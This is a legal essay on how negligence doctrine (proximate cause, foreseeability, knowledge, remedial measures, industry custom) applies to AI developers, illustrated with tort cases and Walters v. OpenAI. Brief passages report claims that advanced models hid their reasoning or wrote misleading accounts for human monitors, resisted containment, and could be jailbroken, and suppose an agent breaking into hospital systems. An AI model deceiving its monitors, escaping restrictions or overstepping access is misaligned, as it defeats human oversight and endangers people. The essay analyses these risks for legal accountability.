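The owners of the two ships sued over the same fire and won on different evidence, in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966). Morts Dock had been reluctant to argue that the oil was an obvious fire hazard, since its own men had gone on welding above it. The shipowners did not have this problem, and their trial judge found that a fire was possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The crew had no such reason, because stopping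 the discharge would have cost nothing.

This second case is more worrying for developers. If an agent does something dangerous once in ten thousand test runs, its developer can't dismiss the danger merely because it is rare. Under Lord Reid's approach, the developer must also consider the cost of preventing it, and a prompt that makes the agent ask before it turns on a stove costs little.

### A paraffin lamp and a bath of cyanide

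Two British decisions from 1963 show how much the outcome of a case can depend on how the accident is described. In the first, the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore, and the younger one knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending flames thirty feet into the air, and the boy fell in and was badly burned.

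The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected the claim, although they accepted that burns from a spilled lamp were foreseeable. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them. Lord Guest saw a burning accident whether the flame lit liquid paraffin or vapour. Lord Jenkins pointed out that under the lower courts' approach, a boy could recover damages if he set his clothes alight with a lamp but not if the lamp blew up in his face. Lord Reid explained that the accident came from "a known source of danger", which had merely behaved unpredictably.

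Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Workers at a factory treated metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide heated to 800 degrees Celsius. Someone knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later the bath erupted and burned several bystanders, including Doughty. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years. Experiments after the accident revealed that great heat made the material release water, which turned to steam.

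Doughty's lawyer argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable and that the eruption was just a bigger splash. The judges disagreed. Lord Pearce, who had called the explosion in *Hughes* "but a variant of the foreseeable", thought it quite unrealistic to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

The precautions explain the difference between the two decisions better than the kind of injury does, since both victims suffered burns. A watchman posted at the manhole to keep children away from the lamps would also have prevented the explosion. Precautions against a splash, which would have travelled about a foot, would not have protected people standing further away from an eruption that no one knew was possible.

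The stove fire resembles *Hughes*. Everyone knows that stoves start fires, and a confirmation prompt meant to prevent ordinary accidents would have prevented this odd one. A developer could more plausibly rely on *Doughty* if its agent had sent a routine command to a smart lock and the lock's battery had exploded because of a chemical reaction that scientists discovered only afterwards.

### The risks that made the conduct careless

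The Third Restatement explicitly links precaution and harm. Section 29 limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", as Reynolds and Scales (2010) quote it for defence lawyers. The drafters also replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". According to Steenson (2023), the central question is whether the harm was of the same general type as the harms that made the conduct wrongful.

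A jury can first list the risks that gave the defendant a reason to act differently, then check whether the plaintiff's injury came from one of them. In the Restatement's illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might have gone off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the broken toe.

Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). The defendants had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard. Weeks later a storm blew part of it onto the road, where a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. One reason to secure large objects near a road is that they may end up on it, even if the full story sounds like bad luck. The court held that a jury should decide the claim.

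If the developer in the stove example was careless to let the agent turn on heating appliances without permission, the most obvious reason is the risk of fire. The resident's burns fall within that risk, and so would a broken ankle if she fell while escaping. If the glow from the stove ring kept her awake and she crashed her car the next day, her claim for the crash would very probably fail, like the methotrexate patient's claim over the falling tree.

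Under Section 29, someone still has to describe the risks, and the Restatement's commentary accepts that no rule can settle how general the description should be. But the section does give a reason for choosing one description over another. The plaintiff has to name the precaution that the developer omitted, and that precaution is meant to address only some dangers. Her lawyers therefore need to think about proximate cause when they decide which conduct to call careless.

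### When someone else's act comes in between

A defendant can argue that a third person's conduct was a superseding cause, but in California the defendant must prove it. The state's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, requires proof that the other person acted after the defendant did, that a reasonable person would find the other person's conduct highly unusual, and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. The defendant must also show that the resulting harm was different in kind from what the defendant could have expected, so the parties can again dispute how broadly to describe the harm.

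The defence fails if the third person's conduct was what the defendant should have guarded against. The Restatement (Second) of Torts already took this position on foreseeable crimes and carelessness. The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding" but, according to H2O, reaches much the same conclusions. Its section 34 applies the test from section 29 even when an independent act helped cause the harm. Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct.

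Suppose a stranger guesses the weak default password on the home agent and tells it to turn on the stove. If the developer was careless in shipping that password, the intruder's act doesn't break the chain of causation, because passwords are meant to keep intruders out. The same reasoning could apply to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. But if the developer's carelessness left the stove on, and a guest used it to light a newspaper and set fire to a neighbour's shed, the guest's act would break the chain, because preventing arson isn't the reason for controlling a stove.

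Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) object that the Restatement's sections, read together, create a broad liability for "negligent enabling". They read the cases as holding people liable for making someone else's wrong possible, but only on a limited set of grounds. A developer could use this argument against a plaintiff who relies only on the foreseeability of misuse. It would help less in the password case, where the developer had supplied the lock.

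### The claim that nobody can foresee what a learned system will do

Some writers go further and argue that a system which learns its behaviour is unpredictable by nature, so its maker can't foresee its mistakes at all. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that Matthias thought society would have to choose between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for what they do.

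Yavar Bathaee put the argument in legal terms in 2018. In Abungu's summary, Bathaee observes that AI models find hidden patterns in vast datasets, devise unintuitive solutions and rely on relationships among so many variables that no human can visualise them. If the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, a court can hardly expect a reasonable person to do so. Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) reports a related suggestion that a system's learning experiences could make its conduct a superseding cause of the harm.

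The older precedents answer much of this. Under *Hughes*, liability does not depend on foreseeing the agent's exact route from frozen pipes to a hot ring, which Bathaee is right to say nobody could have predicted. The suggestion about superseding causes is weaker still, because the developer's duty was to take care over the agent's own behaviour. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, points out that erratic people must still meet the standard of a reasonable person, and she would not excuse an erratic model's "human handlers" either. She discusses *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. He was held liable when it caught fire.

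Two other legal scholars take a middle position. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence law should be refined for AI, not overhauled, and would allow liability if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Gabriel Weil accepts that some failures, such as complex misalignment or malicious misuse, are much harder to anticipate than others. But he wants judges deciding proximate cause to hold developers liable if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not.

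Abungu agrees with both but thinks they never fully explain why courts should respond to unpredictability by widening the range of foreseeable harm instead of narrowing it. His own explanation draws on a 2024 article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about how engineers decide what to leave out of a problem. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the water and beans come from. Selbst and his colleagues argue that such decisions imply claims about who is responsible for what.

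Abungu applies this to the design of AI models. Developers choose transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because simpler and more transparent designs are less accurate. With reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to obtain it, knowing that they cannot specify its behavior in every situation. He therefore thinks opacity and unpredictability shouldn't excuse them.

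He considers three objections:

- Unpredictability may be intrinsic to complex systems, which develop abilities that no one planned. Abungu replies that building such systems is still a choice, and that more thoughtful design could significantly reduce the problem.
- AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, which suggests that they haven't ignored it. He answers that this work is a reaction to problems their designs created, and that it comes second to performance.
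- The whole industry uses these methods, so they may simply be reasonable. He replies that courts have often found an industry's customs inadequate.

The first objection is stronger than Abungu allows. His more transparent alternatives include decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, none of which could do the work of a modern agent. Using them would have meant not building the product, and a jury is unlikely to call the decision to build it careless in itself. His argument does work against the excuse that the agent was unpredictable, since a company that knowingly sells such an agent has foreseen that it may misbehave. The argument is stronger still when applied to smaller decisions. The stove's developer may not have been able to make its model transparent, but it could choose which appliances the agent controlled and when the agent had to ask. California has gone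 further and barred the autonomy defence by statute.

Herbosch and Weil's position is sufficient for most cases, provided that courts don't describe the general risk too broadly. "The agent might do something harmful" covers every possible injury, so it doesn't limit liability. A jury can use a narrower description, such as "the agent might start a fire", to decide which precautions to look for and which injuries count.

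### Mixed descriptions and hindsight

A common mistake is to use a description of the harm at the wrong stage. The Scottish judges in *Hughes* made this mistake when they required the workmen to have foreseen the explosion itself. A plaintiff makes the opposite mistake if she wins on duty by pointing to the risk of injury from a malfunction and then relies on the same description to prove proximate cause.

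Hindsight is harder to correct. Viscount Simonds wrote in the first *Wagon Mound* case that "after the event even a fool is wise." Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by giving people evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group read it as a hearing held before any flood, and 24% thought the precaution was warranted. Another group read parallel material as a trial after a flood had damaged property, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The second group also thought the flood had been more likely. A third group read the trial version with an instruction meant to counteract hindsight, but the instruction made no significant difference.

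Susan and Gary LaBine tested a situation closer to the chatbot suits in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (1996). Participants judged a therapist's handling of a potentially dangerous patient. The therapist's actions were the same in every version, but 24% of participants who were told that the patient had become violent called the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those told nothing about the outcome and 6% of those told that there had been no violence.

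Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń found the same effect in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023). People who knew of a harmful outcome rated the harm as more probable, and so judged the person who caused it more negligent. Some of the remedies Kneer and Skoczeń tried reduced the bias, which is more encouraging than Kamin and Rachlinski's result.

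Most mock-juror research involving AI has so far been about doctors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half of the participants sided with the patient if an AI system had also missed the bleed, but nearly three-quarters did if the system had detected it. This suggests that jurors find a mistake less excusable when they know that something else got the answer right, though the experiment didn't test hindsight directly, because the patient was harmed in every version. A plaintiff suing a developer could use this effect by showing that a rival's model handled the same request safely.

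Hindsight could distort the stove case in a similar way. After the fire, it seems obvious that an agent told to "keep the kitchen warm" might turn on the stove, and a jury may blame the developer for missing it. The developer's best protection is evidence from before the accident, such as a record of the dangers it considered when it gave the agent control of the stove. The same record could defeat its defence if an engineer had listed fire as a danger and nobody had acted on it.

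## What the developer knew or should have found out

According to the case summary in OpenCasebook's *Products Liability*, there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick, and that nobody had carried one out. MacPherson never claimed that Buick knew about the defect. Courts treat a defendant as knowing whatever reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what people at the company knew. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so an engineer's discovery can count as the company's knowledge even if no executive hears of it.

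Either kind of knowledge can support a negligence claim. If the developer never asked its model about methotrexate, the arthritis patient could argue that a few test questions would have exposed the error. Her claim would be stronger if an engineer had seen the model recommend a daily dose and the company had released the model anyway. Actual knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a defendant was malicious or recklessly indifferent to other people's rights.

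### Two asbestos cases

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969. His clothes were thick with asbestos dust by the end of each day, and he and his workmates told each other that the dust dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and a year later he lost a lung to mesothelioma, a cancer. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial.

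In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected asbestos manufacturers' argument that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. One expert had testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles about the effects of asbestos appeared before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the danger was common knowledge in the 1930s. During Borel's career as an insulation worker, none of the manufacturers warned workers like him or tested how their products affected them.

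The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. An expert must at least keep up with scientific research, and courts presume that a manufacturer knows that research. A manufacturer must also test its products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and can't simply wait for others to report a danger. The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court explained that foreseeability in a claim over a missing warning means the same as it does in negligence.

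The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes at least that long to appear. An AI developer would have the same problem if it tested its chatbot only on single questions and cited the results as proof that the chatbot was safe for people who talked to it every day for months. An expert would notice that the tests were too short to detect harm that develops over months of use.

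In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court limited what manufacturers must find out. Carl Anderson, an electrician, blamed his lung disease on asbestos at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard, where he had worked from 1941 to 1976. The manufacturers wanted to show that even leading scientists could not have known that their products were dangerous at the concentrations involved. The court allowed this evidence because a manufacturer has to warn only of risks that are "known or knowable".

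Anderson had sued in strict liability, under which a manufacturer must warn of risks that could be known from the best generally recognised science of the time. In negligence, it must warn of risks that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known and warned about. The results can differ if the manufacturer's own tests contradict outside research. A jury might then decide that the company had reasonably trusted its tests, which would defeat a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim. Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting in part, thought the distinction often made little difference in practice.

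Asbestos research appeared in medical journals that any manufacturer could read. Ramakrishnan points out that much of the leading expertise on AI, by contrast, is in the companies that build the models. An expert who read only published papers would therefore know less than a leading developer's staff. This makes the duty to test more important for AI than the duty to keep up with research. If a developer's tests reveal a danger that no outside scientist has noticed, the danger is already known for legal purposes.

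### Why the release date matters

Both courts asked what the manufacturer knew or could have known when it sold the product. A paper published in 2026 can't show that a developer should have recognised a danger in 2024, although it may describe older evidence that does.

What a developer knew or should have known may need to be judged at more than one date, however. Borel's exposure continued until 1968, and the Fifth Circuit noted that the failure to warn him about his last exposures might have been enough to injure him. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in a similar position, since it can change or withdraw the model at any time. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By analogy, a developer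 that learns in March that its chatbot reinforces delusions can't defend what the chatbot does in April by pointing to what it knew at launch.

The release date matters more if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it can't recall downloaded copies. Many states may still expect it to warn of serious dangers it discovers later. In either case, the patient's lawyers would need to establish which version of the model answered her and what information the developer had by then.

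### Evidence of knowledge, from strongest to weakest

No legal rule ranks these kinds of evidence, and a detailed warning from an outsider can be worth more than a vague one from an employee. But this is the usual order:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the plaintiff must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results and staff warnings | The developer actually knew of the danger | A reasonable developer would have done more about it |
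| The developer's system cards and incident reports | The developer had acknowledged the risk by a certain date | Its precautions were inadequate despite its openness |
| Warnings from outside researchers | An expert would have known of the danger | The finding applied to this model |
| Incidents at rival firms | Products of this type can cause this harm | This model had a similar flaw |
| General academic speculation | The possibility deserved investigation | The danger was real and a test would have found it |

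The suit over Adam Raine's death illustrates the strongest kind. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to a week. It also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws). Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's reply that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests "regarding user mental health". If the family proves its allegations, it will have strong evidence that OpenAI knowingly cut its testing short. The family would still have to show that longer testing would have revealed the danger to users like Adam, and a test report describing the same behaviour would show that.

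Some documents that plaintiffs obtain in discovery later become public. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, describes unsealed court evidence in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Those warnings were about an industry's survival, but a jury would take equally frank messages about a physical danger very seriously.

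Records of users' conversations are harder to rank. In December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). A conversation on a company's servers does not prove that anyone there read it. To show actual knowledge, a plaintiff would need further evidence, such as proof that a filter had flagged the account and an employee had reviewed it. To show constructive knowledge, she would have to argue that a reasonable developer would have looked for threats. OpenAI will probably face the same two arguments over its claim, reported by Law360, that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned.

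An agent's logs might contain a prediction of the accident. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care, in order to trace responsibility back to people. Suppose the home agent's log showed that it had considered the risk of fire before turning on the stove. That would be good evidence that the developer could have programmed the agent to stop and ask, but weak evidence of what the developer knew, because the agent made the prediction long after it was released.

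System cards are easier to obtain, since developers publish them. If a card reports that a model sometimes encouraged delusions in tests, its developer would struggle to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable. The developer may reply that it measured the problem, reduced it and told the public, but a system card is a poor way to warn users. Few pharmacy customers read system cards, and the Fifth Circuit required warnings that were likely to reach the insulation workers themselves, not just the contractors who employed them.

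A developer's incident reports can show that a similar accident had already happened. In the California Supreme Court's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a passenger was seriously hurt when a Scout vehicle plunged into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gearbox. The court allowed expert testimony about two other Scouts whose gearboxes had failed, one before his accident and one after. It explained that other accidents can help prove a defect or the manufacturer's knowledge if the circumstances are similar, though only the earlier accident could show what the company knew beforehand. All three gearboxes contained the same alloy, but an AI developer can often say that an earlier incident involved a different version of its model, and the judge will have to decide whether the difference matters.

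If an outside researcher emails a developer about a flaw, the developer has actual knowledge of the warning. If the researcher only publishes it, the developer has at least constructive knowledge once a competent expert would have read it. A developer that tries to reproduce the flaw and fails may reasonably reject the warning, as *Anderson* suggests, but a developer that never tries does not have that excuse.

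Incidents at rival firms are less direct evidence of a risk, but they can still give a developer reason to investigate. The first reported cases of asbestosis were among textile workers, and the Fifth Circuit included studies of textile factories in its account of what insulation manufacturers could have known. Similarly, after one company's chatbot encourages a suicide, competitors have good reason to test their own chatbots for the same behavior.

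A paper that only speculates about agents deceiving their makers would not show that the danger was knowable. But a developer must test more when the possible harm is greater, so it may have to investigate a possible catastrophe on weaker evidence than would require it to investigate a minor harm.

### What staff fears would prove

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources for the claim that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Suppose one of the companies released such a model, and an agent built on it broke into a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death.

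The article would prove little by itself. Courts usually exclude anonymous press statements as hearsay when a party offers them to prove that what they say is true. The family might use the article for the narrower purpose of showing that the company had heard about these concerns, since both companies responded to them. The family would need the underlying messages and test results, or testimony from the employees, to prove anything more.

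A general belief that a model is "too unsafe" also doesn't identify a precaution that would have prevented the break-in. The sources did tell Mills some more specific things, including that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. A log of an agent escaping its restrictions would be much better evidence than a colleague's opinion that it might escape them.

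Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A company could therefore argue that it considered both views and made a reasonable choice. Warnings about an early version would lose force if the company had added effective safeguards before release, but they could support punitive damages if it had released the model unchanged. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

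Staff beliefs would most weaken a defence based on testing. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A company whose own experts believe this can't easily present a passed safety test as proof that a very capable model was safe. Keeping the model in-house wouldn't avoid the problem, because negligence law applies to a company's internal use of a model as well as to its release. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

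### Fixes made after an injury

Suppose the developer adds a drug-reference check a week after the methotrexate patient goes into hospital. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) prevents her lawyers from using the check to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters' notes explain that a repair isn't an admission of fault. The rule rejects the idea, in the words of a nineteenth-century English judge, that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The drafters gave more weight to the concern that companies might put off safety improvements if juries could treat them as evidence of fault.

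This protection covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury. If the developer had corrected the error in its consumer app in January but hadn't corrected the pharmacy's version before the patient overdosed in March, the patient could tell the jury about the January fix. A model may injure many people over several months, so a fix that one plaintiff can't mention may be important evidence for someone hurt later.

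The patient could also use a later fix to show that a precaution was feasible, if the developer disputes that. For example, if the developer tells the jury that no practical check could have caught the error, she could respond that it introduced one a week later. The developer can usually keep the fix out of evidence by conceding that the check was feasible, but it can then no longer argue otherwise. Many federal courts exclude only evidence of the fix itself, so the jury may still see the investigation that led to it.

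State rules on evidence of later fixes vary. California's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), bars such evidence as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. In *Ault*, the manufacturer had switched from aluminium to iron gearboxes three years after the accident, and the court held that the jury could hear about the change because the statute did not apply to strict liability. The majority thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk countless further lawsuits by leaving its product unimproved just to keep evidence out of one trial. Justice William Clark argued in dissent that carmakers alter hundreds of things in each new model, often for reasons unrelated to safety. His point applies even more strongly to AI developers, which frequently update their models to cut costs or adjust the models' tone.

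A California jury hearing both kinds of claim against OpenAI might therefore have to consider a fix when deciding strict liability but ignore it when deciding negligence. The federal rule excludes evidence of the fix for both. New York State Courts' *Subsequent Remedial Measures* lets plaintiffs use a design change to prove a manufacturing defect, but not negligence. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* follows the federal approach but also lets a plaintiff prove a defect with the manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser. If a court treated a model as a product, a plaintiff could use a developer's email to Texas customers about a flaw as evidence of a defect.

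### Whether liability punishes developers for looking

That Texas rule is a small example of a wider problem. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests for a danger may produce evidence that its model caused the plaintiff's injury and that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. The company can offer those records as proof of care, but he thinks a purely self-interested company would often prefer not to test.

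Makers of toxic chemicals have long had this incentive. Ramakrishnan considers it more troubling in AI, because no regulator makes AI developers test and report as chemical companies and carmakers must, and because society depends on a few developers to discover poorly understood dangers, such as models that evade human control. The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. Victims of a cyberattack will find it hard to prove which model the attacker used if he ran a downloaded copy, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can keep logs. Offering a model for download, the riskier form of release, may therefore leave less evidence against the developer.

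The duty to test reduces the benefit of ignorance, since a company that refuses to test is still responsible for what it should have found. But the plaintiff then has to show what a test that nobody ran would have found. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, argues that this makes factual cause hard to prove. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Other courts are not always as favourable to plaintiffs.

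A developer that did not know about its model's dangerous behaviour would also lose its usual defence. In every case Ramakrishnan found where an AI developer responded to a claim over such behaviour, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, not that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Reasonable precautions are difficult to prove without test records.

Privilege rules usually let developers withhold documents prepared for litigation and confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice. Developers can't use these rules to hide the underlying facts, or protect a routine safety test by sending a lawyer a copy. A company could have its lawyers direct more of its testing, but its engineers might then learn less from the results. Congress created a special privilege in 2005 for information that hospitals report to patient safety organisations.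 A similar law for AI might encourage franker testing, but it could also deprive plaintiffs of their best evidence.

Mandatory reporting would give companies less reason to stay silent, but a company could still avoid discovering anything it had to report. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone and have failed to discover and disclose the incident, or have not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, executives and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire those experts. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, and wants independent parties to have legal power to check developers' investigations before anyone is hurt.

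His argument is most convincing for dangers that only the developer can discover, because a plaintiff may not know which test the developer should have run. It is weaker for false answers and harmful conversations, because users often have transcripts and the problem is likely to come out even if the developer does not look for it.

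## What counts as industry custom among AI developers

Once a jury has heard what the developer knew, it can compare the developer's precautions with those of its rivals. Whichever side relies on an industry custom has to prove it, like any other fact. This is fairly easy in a trade where everyone works from the same printed code, but harder with AI developers, who are few, keep much of their work secret, and began publishing safety policies only in 2023.

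### How a party proves a custom

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a shower door shattered and badly cut a New York tenant. The door was ordinary glass but looked like safety glass. The tenant's expert testified that builders had commonly used shatterproof glass in bathrooms since the 1950s. The tenant also produced bulletins from safety organisations, and the landlord's own manager admitted that landlords who replaced such doors customarily chose plastic or safety glass. New York's highest court held that this evidence could support a verdict for the tenant, but ordered a new trial because the jury had wrongly heard about a statute. The court explained that a custom need not be universal, but must be well enough defined in the defendant's line of business that the defendant knew or should have known of it.

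The methotrexate patient would first have to identify the developer's line of business. Her lawyers might compare the developer with companies that supply drug information, which presumably check doses against a reference work. The developer would rather be compared with other makers of general-purpose models, which may take no special precautions with drug information. Her comparison is more persuasive if the developer knew that pharmacies were licensing its model.

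No fixed share of firms must follow a practice for it to count as a custom. A jury could find a custom when most leading developers follow a practice, even if many smaller ones don't. If only one rival takes a precaution, the plaintiff can still use that to show the precaution was feasible.

Most proof of industry custom comes from expert witnesses. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quotes a 2009 appeal ruling that, in Georgia, evidence of a profession's customs "would normally come from an expert". A plaintiff suing an AI developer may struggle to find an expert, because many of the people who know how the leading companies test their models work for those companies. She can subpoena documents from the defendant's rivals, but they will probably object that the documents contain trade secrets. Her expert can also rely on published surveys of the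 industry, even if they are hearsay, as long as other experts in the field would reasonably do so.

Many courts also let a jury consider a voluntary safety code as evidence of what a trade regards as safe, and an expert can explain how widely firms follow it. A code is most useful when it names a specific precaution, because the jury can then check whether the defendant took it.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

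Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, sued OpenAI without offering evidence of this kind, and lost. The case began on 3 May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised passages Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not retrieve documents. When he kept trying, it told him that Walters had embezzled money as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

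Walters had never held either post. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) states that ChatGPT supplied the full text of a complaint in a lawsuit that did not exist. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Under Georgia law he had to prove at least ordinary negligence, which depends on what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, reported that all the major language models could invent facts, and that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce the problem by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then refining them with human feedback. He added that no developer could feasibly check the accuracy of each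 answer as the model produced it.

Walters did not rebut this evidence. In his brief, he wrongly stated that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, and added that negligence was ordinarily a question for the jury anyway. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that his lawyer told the court that "a prudent man" would not unleash a system that makes up false statements about people.

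Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. She noted that OpenAI's expert had called its efforts "industry-leading" and that Walters had produced no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have used. She also rejected the "prudent man" argument. She reasoned that treating a developer as negligent merely because it knew its model could make mistakes would be strict liability, since the developer could not operate a model at all, however careful it was.

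Cason's answer to that argument is sound, but Walters could have made a narrower argument. For example, he could have argued that ChatGPT should not have described a document it had just said it couldn't open, and called an expert to testify about whether rival chatbots did the same. He could also have disputed which industry's customs applied. Cason asked what a reasonable publisher would do, but the evidence she accepted was about AI developers. The difference matters because a newspaper that printed an unchecked accusation of embezzlement would have trouble defending its procedures.

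The ruling is a weak precedent for injury cases. It comes from a trial court, and Cason had two other grounds for dismissing the claim: a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and what he already knew, and Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. She also found that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove more than negligence. Inforrm (2026), a media law blog, questions whether courts will give such warnings as much weight once people routinely trust AI.

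Custom matters more in a Georgia defamation case than in an ordinary injury case. In the appeal ruling that OpenAI quoted, the court held that the negligence standard is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself." In an injury case, custom is only evidence, and the plaintiff can argue that the whole trade was careless, as a court found in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios.

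In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued OpenAI, but he sees a problem in the court's reliance on industry practice. As the market leader, OpenAI essentially sets the standard courts will judge it by, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may lack the resources to do so. He adds that lawsuits can become very expensive when the parties argue over what the industry is and whether a defendant should have adopted newer, more effective methods.

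Goldman's concern is most serious if one company leads in everything, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked Anthropic first in five areas of safety practice and OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment. A plaintiff can therefore compare the defendant with whichever company is best at the precaution that would have prevented her injury. Evidence that the defendant leads the industry overall doesn't rebut that comparison.

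### What developers do now

The same index is probably the most useful survey of current practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The counts below come from the experts' findings.

| Practice | Companies following it | Weakness as proof of custom |
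|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5 of 9, at least in part | xAI's tests had large gaps, and Meta's omitted manipulation |
| Outside testing | At least 4 of 9 | Almost none of it was truly independent |
| Published safety framework | 5 of 9 | Few thresholds were expressed in numbers |
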